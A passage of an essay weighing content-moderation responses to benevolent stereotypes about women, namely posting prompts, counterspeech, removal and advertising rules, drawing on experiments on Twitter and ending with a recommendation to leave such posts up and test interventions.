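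The best test of prompting is a randomised experiment on Twitter, in which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) found that users who saw a prompt before posting an offensive tweet went on to post 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who didn't. The effect is modest and may not carry over to C, because people usually know when they are being rude, whereas someone who writes C thinks she is being kind. She may be grateful for a suggestion or find it patronising, and users would quickly learn to ignore the prompt if it raised false alarms.

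Counterspeech answers the stereotype where readers will see it. The platform doesn't need to rule on the post, and the original writer can reply. But the people described usually have to do the work, and observers tend to judge them harshly for objecting to a compliment. Many angry replies to C would also be out of proportion to the offence.

"Men can be gentle too" is a weak answer to C because it assumes that gentleness is normally a woman's trait. "The gentlest engineer I've worked with was called Tom, and the bluntest was called Ruth" is better because it describes individuals without implying a norm for men or women.

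Hangartner and colleagues (2021) tested replies to xenophobic tweets in an experiment with 1,350 Twitter users. Replies that appealed to empathy for the targets led some users to delete tweets and write fewer xenophobic ones, but the effects were small. Humorous replies and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on benevolent stereotypes, and people who write those often believe they already feel empathy.

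Removal would spare readers the stereotype altogether. The best justification for it is Kay and colleagues' finding that praise for Black athletes encouraged harmful beliefs more than an unfavourable stereotype did. If that result held generally, a platform that removes insults but allows compliments would keep the more harmful posts. A rule against all stereotypes would also save moderators from deciding whether a post is kind or hostile.

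One set of studies about one stereotype is too little evidence to justify removing millions of ordinary remarks. A rule against benevolent stereotypes would remove posts by people who take pride in their own group, teachers who encourage girls and, if the classifier ignores attribution, the woman who wrote post E. Many of these writers would not know what they had done wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested whether removing benevolent stereotypes changes what a community believes.

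The case for stricter rules is stronger in advertising, where companies pay to show a message to people who didn't ask for it. TikTok's *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying* bans advertisers from using "harmful stereotypes" to express or encourage hatred, contempt or disgust. That rule still addresses hostility, so an advertisement praising women as naturally gifted at housework might be allowed. A platform could extend the rule to cover such praise in advertisements without restricting users' conversations.

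For ordinary posts, the sensible starting point is to leave C up, suggest better wording to the writer of D unless she is replying to someone, and take no action against the writer of E. A platform could then show randomly chosen users either prompts or fewer recommended posts like C, and measure whether those users' own posts about women change.
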